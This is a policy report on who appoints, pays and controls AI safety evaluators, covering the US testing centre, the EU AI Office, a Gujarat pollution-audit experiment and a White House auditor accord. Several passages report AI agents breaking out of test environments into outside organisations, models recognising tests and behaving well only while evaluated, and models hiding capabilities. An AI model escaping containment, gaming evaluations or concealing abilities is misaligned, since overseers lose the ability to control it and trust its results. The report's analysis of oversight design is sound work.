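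On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would date their involvement to about the time Burns was removed. September's request to withhold new models from Britain also reportedly came from Cairncross's office.

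The AP followed on 8 November with a report citing two former officials, again anonymous, who said people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre. An informal reporting line is harder to examine than a formal one because there may be no written order showing who gave which instruction.

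### Capture by a government

Companies and governments can influence an evaluator by the same four routes.

| Route | How an industry could use it | How a government could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a lenient evaluator, or offer its staff jobs | Remove a director it distrusts, or leave the post empty |
| Budget | Pay the evaluator, or stop hiring it after a harsh verdict | Cut its funds, or reward welcome results |
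| Secrecy | Delay or narrow publication by contract | Classify a result, or order the evaluator not to publish |
| Reporting line | Demand to approve drafts | Put the evaluator under officials with a stake in the answer |

Capture by a company and capture by a government bias findings in different ways. A company nearly always wants its product to be found safe, so a reader who distrusts the evaluator can discount favourable findings and take unfavourable ones seriously. A government may want a mild report on a national champion and a harsh one on a foreign rival, or on a domestic company it is in dispute with. The Trump administration has had such a dispute with Anthropic, which it designated a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. If the centre now published a damning report on an Anthropic model,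 outsiders would struggle to tell whether the findings reflected flaws in the model or political pressure on the centre.

Governments also have stronger tools than companies because they can prosecute an evaluator who reveals classified results, rather than just sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The usual remedy for industry capture, having public officials appoint and pay the evaluator, makes capture by the government easier.

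A company with influence over the president could also influence the centre through the officials its testers report to. Some critics in the AP's report fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in this way, in deference to the tech industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) likewise argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

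The events of 2026 involve three of the four routes: appointment, secrecy and the reporting line. Nobody has tied the centre's small budget to an unwelcome finding, but a small budget limits what the centre can test even if nobody intends it to.

### The case for secrecy and for closeness to the president

There is a good reason for some secrecy. If testers find that a model can break into a widely used system, a public report might tell criminals which model to use and where to aim it before anyone has fixed the weakness. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepts the NSA's role on security grounds, but in the same letter asks the administration to let the centre publish where possible because other researchers build on its results.

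Security is a much stronger reason to keep methods secret than to keep results secret. Britain's institute published how often GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated network, and at what cost, without explaining how to carry out the attack. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose publishing ratings, giving developers confidential findings, and keeping the details of dangerous abilities classified. Nguyen and Tabassi formerly held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST. They and Duffy want these tiers in place before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set its limits. Security also doesn't explain why the centre would stop reporting on Chinese models' censorship, since those findings wouldn't help a hacker.

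The argument for closeness is stronger, because the centre's results have had so little effect. The centre seems to have tested the model only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable with export controls. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results had little influence on it. Accurate findings protect nobody if decision-makers don't use them, and staff who work beside Cairncross and Kratsios might get their results read. Some people also told the AP that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money.

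The centre could gain the White House's attention without giving up control of its reports. A weather service can warn the president about a hurricane before it warns the public, without letting the president edit the forecast. Similarly, a rule could give the White House the centre's findings early but bar it from changing them, and set a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary.

### What would show that someone had changed a finding

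By early December 2026, nobody had published evidence that officials had altered any of the centre's findings. The reporting describes withheld reports and a changed chain of command, which make alteration easier but do not prove that it happened.

The clearest proof of political interference would be two versions of a report with different conclusions from the same test data. Emails or sworn testimony could then establish who asked for the change and whether there was an innocent reason, such as a scoring error. A competent outsider could also detect a false summary from the raw results, for example if a model had succeeded in eight of ten attacks but the report called its ability limited.

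Comparing the centre's results with another laboratory's would give weaker evidence of political influence. If the centre rated one model far safer than the British institute did, the difference would mean little, because the two might have used different software or budgets. It would mean more if the centre were consistently more lenient than other evaluators towards companies the White House favours and harsher towards the rest. Nobody can look for that pattern while the centre publishes no reports on American models.

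The NSA's part of the system is even harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. As a result, either an honest mistake or a political decision could go unnoticed.

### Repairing the centre

Several proposals would keep the testing inside government and protect it better. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would establish the centre in law and require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months. The committee's AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or leave without a director. It would offer less protection against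 a repeat of what happened in April, because the reported objection to Burns concerned a former employer, not a lack of qualifications.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding independent assessors to the NSA's process, drawn from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which would also designate them as assessors. They could catch technical errors and would be well protected against industry capture, but much less so against government pressure.

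### A FINRA for AI

Google's proposal would move much of the work out of government. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a frontier AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

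An independent board would make it harder for the White House to remove a director within days. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry representatives, a rule meant to stop brokers from taking control. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection can weaken as the public members acquire conflicts of interest.

Industry funding would free the body from dependence on the administration's budget but expose it to pressure from the companies. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. A compulsory levy on every developer would at least stop companies from shopping around for an evaluator, but while participation remained voluntary, a company that disliked a result could leave. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore tie multi-year funding to model access, including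 access to models that companies use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its models. They would also fund the writing of safety standards entirely with non-industry money.

The proposal does least to address secrecy. FINRA's inspections have never produced national security secrets, but an AI testing body's work soon would, and its access to every unreleased model would make it a prime target for spies. Intelligence agencies would want a say in how it worked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearance advise on the tests without writing them. The body's reporting line would depend on who supervised it. If it answered to the same White House officials who now direct the centre, the main change would be that industry funded it.

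### Evaluators inside the labs and a power to block training

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants legislation that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the labs and lets the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

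In a September essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht says the work of evaluators inside a company would include reading logs, following internal chat and questioning executives. Leicht would give the job to independent organisations because they have the expertise and do not belong to any of the departments competing for control of AI policy, so their skills would not be lost whichever department won. Leicht also thinks putting government employees inside private companies would be too intrusive.

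This would weaken the government's hold over appointments if officials could not dismiss evaluators for unwelcome reports. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does. Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them, since a company could no longer punish a harsh report by withdrawing the invitation. That is plausible, but evaluators with a legal right of entry could still befriend the staff or hope for a job at the company. Leicht suggests rotating the evaluators and concedes that the problem remains unsolved.

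The power to block training would give the British and American testers a way to act on a bad result, which both lack. It would also give officials a much stronger reason to want to control the result. An administration could stop a disfavoured company's training run and cite a classified finding that outsiders could not examine. To guard against this, the law would need to require published criteria, a written decision and an appeal to a court that could see the classified evidence.

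David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). People often use the phrase for rules that let established firms keep out competitors. There is reason to worry about that here, because Anthropic could afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new company could, and its staff know more about testing frontier models than most of the officials who would write the rules.

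But the plan would also have real drawbacks for Anthropic. The waiting period would most affect the developer with the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the most likely to have it. The company would also give the power to stop its training to a government that has already blocked two of its models. An exemption for small developers would answer much of Sacks's objection, but the objection would be hard to answer if Anthropic's staff wrote the tests that its competitors had to pass.

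## The EU AI Office: a regulator with power to demand access and impose fines

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American testing centres lack. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand access to a model and test it. The Commission can also fine the developer or order the model off the European market. The only power the Commission is publicly known to have used in the first four months is the mildest, requesting information.

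### What the law allows

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers all general-purpose models. It adds duties for models "with systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The first of these duties is to evaluate the model (*Article 55*, Future of Life Institute).

The enforcement powers are in *Article 91* (information), *Article 92* (evaluation), *Article 93* (measures) and *Article 101* (fines) of the AI Act. The European Commission's published version, dated 27 July 2026, flags passages changed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but flags none in these four articles.

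| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through experts, and request access to it | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
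| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

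The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can order a model's withdrawal without meeting this condition, but a developer that lost its European market would probably challenge the order in court, where the Commission would still need evidence. A developer can end the matter early by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

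In July 2026, the Commission added detailed rules in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission may ask for a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), access to the computers that host it, and whatever access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. This prevents the developer from reading the test questions in the logs and training the model to pass them.

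In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Fines take longer, since the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

### How the scientific panel can raise an alert

Outside experts can prompt the office to act. The Commission appointed 60 experts to a Scientific Panel for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

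The Commission set the procedure for alerts in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). An alert needs the support of a majority of members, or 31 votes on a panel of 60. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. Members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the office publishes their declarations of interest.

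The panel depends on the office for anything that isn't public. If a member wants a developer's documents, a third of the panel has to back the request, and the office can still refuse it. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the office requested, so experts who look into a model on their own initiative seem to do it unpaid. The threshold is high because an alert could seriously damage a company, but these rules together make an early warning less likely. No alert had become public by early December 2026.

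### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act states developers' duties in general terms. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, one way to comply with them is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission released in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's part on systemic risk.

A developer that signs the Code first writes a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk, the protections each tier requires and the company's estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Throughout the model's life, the company also runs lighter tests, often automated, at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training.

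The company must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model. It identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four kinds of risk that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. The company also has to develop scenarios for how each risk could cause real-world harm.

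Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer must justify them, and the AI Office can challenge that justification, but the Code doesn't set a level of risk at which a model must be kept off the market.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). One exception covers models that are comparably safe to one already proven safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model at once, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. This exception avoids needless repeat evaluations, but its scope depends heavily on how loosely a developer interprets "comparably".

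The other exception applies when a developer can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. It is the more worrying of the two, because few organisations can do this work and a company close to its launch date has little reason to keep looking.

Under the Code, evaluators are supposed to get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. These are only examples, and Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not define "appropriate" access. This duty applies to tests of a model, whereas Illinois will require audits of the company that develops it.

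The AI Office receives the framework, a report on how the company assessed and protected each model, and reports of serious incidents. The public gets summaries of the framework and the model reports, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*. The Act still applies to Meta. Under *Article 55*, a developer of a systemic-risk model that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Signing may help a company later,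 because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### August to December 2026

The powers took effect just after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in September that requests had gone out, but didn't name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said that not every developer was asked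 because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had not previously raised a recall over actual incidents, Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

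A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen, again without naming companies, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

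Such an investigation can end early, without a fine. By early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against either company and no model evaluations.

The companies may also have a good defence. The Act has an exemption for research, which lawyers quoted in the press say covers testing, and both companies were testing their models when the agents got out. The Commission could reply that signatories of the Code accept a duty to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. That argument is reasonable as a point about good faith, but a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would find it much harder to punish a company for losing control of a model in the laboratory than for selling a dangerous one.

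### Legal power and technical capacity

In July a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* had called for the safety team to grow to 100. If all the new posts went to that team, it would have 76 staff.

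A lawyer can tell whether a developer's report is complete, but judging whether a hacking evaluation ran long enough, or whether a model was hiding what it could do, takes someone who has built such tests. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But one adviser can't make up for a shortage of engineers, given that the British institute needed five months to prepare its hardest simulated network.

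Hiring staff for the office is harder than budgeting for them. The Code's drafters contrast the Commission's usual procedures with those of the British institute, which seeks out candidates in person, hires quickly and pays technical staff well above normal government rates. They warn that many of the people the office needs will otherwise join bodies like the British one.

Contractors could fill part of the gap. Under the July rules, the Commission can appoint experts from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement, so it could have a specialist firm test a model. The Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer under examination may object to an expert who isn't independent. In such a small field, some of the most experienced evaluators will have worked recently for the companies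 they would be examining, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. The office would also still need enough expertise of its own to recognize a bad test, and contractors take much of their knowledge with them when the contract ends.

The office's workload may grow faster than its staff. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Code's drafters wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for firm enforcement, therefore wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

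The AI Office's limited capacity to test models seems to be a manageable problem, because the Office can make developers produce the evidence, fine them for misleading answers and save its own tests for a few doubtful cases. Tax authorities similarly audit only some returns and rely on penalties to deter false ones. This approach only works if developers believe the Office can run those tests, and it hasn't yet shown that it can.

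### Slow rules and late releases

Anton Leicht argues that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission indeed couldn't enforce them for another year. It has moved faster since then, sending its first requests after three weeks, and the emergency procedure allows it to act against a model before a full case.

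The political objection is harder to answer. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a foreign government can use trade talks to press it to drop a case. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape how the rules were enforced for years, and four months have passed without a public decision against anyone.

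Another objection is that developers will release models late in Europe, or not at all. The Act doesn't make them wait for the AI Office's approval, and much of what the Code requires is work that a careful developer would do anyway. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* attributes to Christoph (2026) the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and simply supply more paperwork in Europe. Compliance would then cost too little to justify a delay, but the rules would change little outside Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost so much that signatories will follow the Code worldwide. If so, a developer would save little by skipping Europe, because it would already have done most of the work.

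Neither argument helps if a developer keeps a model out of Europe for other reasons, as Anthropic did in September with Mythos 5.1. A recall has no effect on a model that was never on the European market, and the powers proposed for a British regulator would have the same gap.

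## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who appoints and pays the auditor

The British, American and European testing bodies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much any one rule matters. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Four economists and the state's pollution regulator randomly chose about half of a group of factories, changed how those factories got their auditors, and left the others alone. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the change made auditors much more honest and that the factories then polluted less.

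### Auditors who worked for the plants

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the experiment's funders. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the regulator.

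The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants still chose their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

Judging by their prices, many auditors seem to have skipped at least some of the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

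### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of these, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
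3. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no reason to court them as clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

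Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke. The colleges' repeat readings put the figure at 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings put only 19% there. An auditor inventing a reading would want to choose that range because it is legal but not suspiciously clean.

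Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

The evidence is against the explanation that the new system produced this result by attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system.

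Average pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had a history of violations.

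The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from plants far above them. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalized violations. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties.

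### Why honesty began to pay

Invented numbers can illustrate how the old system rewarded lying. Suppose an auditor who reports a violation has a 30% chance of losing 5 million rupees in future fees, from this plant and others that hear about the report. Telling the truth then costs 1.5 million rupees on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of detection and the penalty is 10 million, lying costs 0.5 million on average, so an auditor who cares only about money will lie.

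If the chance of detection rises to 20%, a false report costs 2 million on average and honesty pays. In general, honesty pays when

*chance of detection × penalty > chance of losing clients × value of their fees*

With these figures, the break-even chance of detection is 15%.

Random assignment and central payment change the other side of the inequality, the auditor's expected loss from telling the truth. A plant that can't choose or dismiss its auditor can't punish an honest one, so that loss falls to nearly nothing, and even a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter false reports.

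The plant can still offer a bribe. If 5% of false reports are caught, any bribe above 0.5 million makes a false report profitable for the auditor. If 20% are caught, the bribe has to exceed 2 million. Independent appointment therefore works better when the auditor's reports are checked. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements also has to invent readings or lose money.

In the actual experiment, 20% was the chance of a repeat reading, not of a penalty, and the researchers announced no penalty in the first year. Pollution also varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between readings proves little. The checks worked by building up a record of each auditor. An auditor who makes ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a check, has an 89% chance of being checked at least once.

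### What the experiment can and cannot separate

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and repeat readings together. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI auditing could learn from other fields, cites the trial as showing that audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool. The whole package of changes did make audits more accurate, but the repeat readings might account for most of the improvement.

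There is weaker evidence on the effects of individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, unless something else changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a repeat reading there, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too. A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, since an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

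The uncertainty matters because Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the state began assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement from the research network behind the study, said the new rules also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But as of 2019 the regulator had not introduced repeat readings at the plants, according to 3ie, and its officials were checking the reports themselves. Without repeat readings, a careful official can spot implausible figures but can't distinguish plausible made-up ones from real readings. We can't tell from the experiment how well this reduced version works.

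India's national rules leave a similar gap. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, call for random assignment, but an auditor's listed duties also include audits that a project's owner assigns. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

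### Credit ratings and company accounts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies depended on fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the plants they audited under the old system. Ignorance explains only part of the agencies' failure to rate securities accurately. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debts sold to investors. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

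In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An issuer could then no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, though it could still take its next security to another agency.

The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Enron's accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and Raji and colleagues describe Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client as a widely accepted cause. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Companies still hire and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress only required audit firms to rotate the lead partner.

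The PCAOB raises the chance of detection and the penalty but leaves the auditor's future fees at risk. This seems to improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than auditors it couldn't. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, though, and may have differed in other ways. Nobody assigned inspections at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

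### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant with the same method. Some claims about AI allow a similar check. If an auditor reports that a model broke into a simulated network in eight attempts out of ten, another laboratory can repeat the test with the same model version, software and budget. It might get six or nine successes by chance, but enough repeat runs would expose an invented result.

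Many safety claims have no agreed measurement. Two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, or whether its model is unlikely to sabotage research. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely verify specific claims, partly because developers haven't made claims specific enough to verify. There is almost no chance of detecting a false report about a vague claim, so even an enormous penalty wouldn't deter one. Independent appointment would still remove a motive to flatter the company, but it wouldn't catch a careless or bribed auditor.

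Developers could narrow this gap by reporting a figure and the test that produced it, instead of making claims such as "our filter is robust". Where a claim still requires judgement, a second auditor could at least check whether the first ran the tests and read the records that its report relies on.

Surprise checks are also less useful for AI. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution-control equipment just for that day, so the colleges arrived unannounced. A model that detects a test from its content can behave well during the test even if the company gets no notice.

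Random assignment would be harder for AI because evaluators are few and specialised. In its first year the experiment drew on 42 audit firms doing much the same work, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organisations have different specialities. Random assignment might send experts on deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. A public body could instead choose a suitable evaluator, which would still take the choice away from the developer. It might also appoint evaluators for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for fields where learning about a client takes time. The risk is that evaluators become more lenient with developers they know. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected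 before.

Brundage and colleagues, who also propose an overseer like the PCAOB, list insurers, funds run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as alternatives to fees from the developer. Insurers have an advantage over the other two because they may have to pay for a risk they underestimate. The group does not yet recommend any of these models, since there is so little evidence on how well they work.

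Even if a central fund paid AI evaluators, those who depend on voluntary access would still risk losing it, which gives them a reason to go easy on developers, just as the risk of losing fees does. Gujarat's auditors didn't have this problem, because the court had ordered the plants to accept audits and a plant that refused could lose its water and electricity.

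## Auditors hired by AI companies under the White House accord and Illinois law

Six large American technology companies are now hiring safety auditors, as they promised in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The terms are similar to those in Gujarat before the experiment, when factories chose and paid their own auditors and many of the auditors' reports were false. From 2028, an Illinois law will require yearly audits of large frontier developers.

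### The accord's four layers

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The two-page accord calls for four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and keep it from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

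Suppose a company has an alarm that sounds when a model under test tries to reach the open internet, and the engineers who run the tests also run the alarm. The internal team might set it off once a month to see whether anyone responds. The external auditor could repeat the drill and read the log of past alarms, and the board committee could ask why any of them went unanswered.

An internal team can examine the company's systems every day and needs no contract to see confidential material. But its members depend for pay and promotion on executives who may not want a launch delayed. Reporting directly to the board makes it harder for those executives to suppress the team's findings, though it helps less if the company's founder has enough votes to replace the directors.

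The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. He was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The deadlines came later, after the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the resulting White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to a board review is less firm, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it by the end of January. Stan (2026),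 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so a company might well ask its new auditor to help write those standards. The auditor would then be judging its own work, a conflict that Desai (2026) warns about in *Schellman CEO*.

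### What Illinois will require

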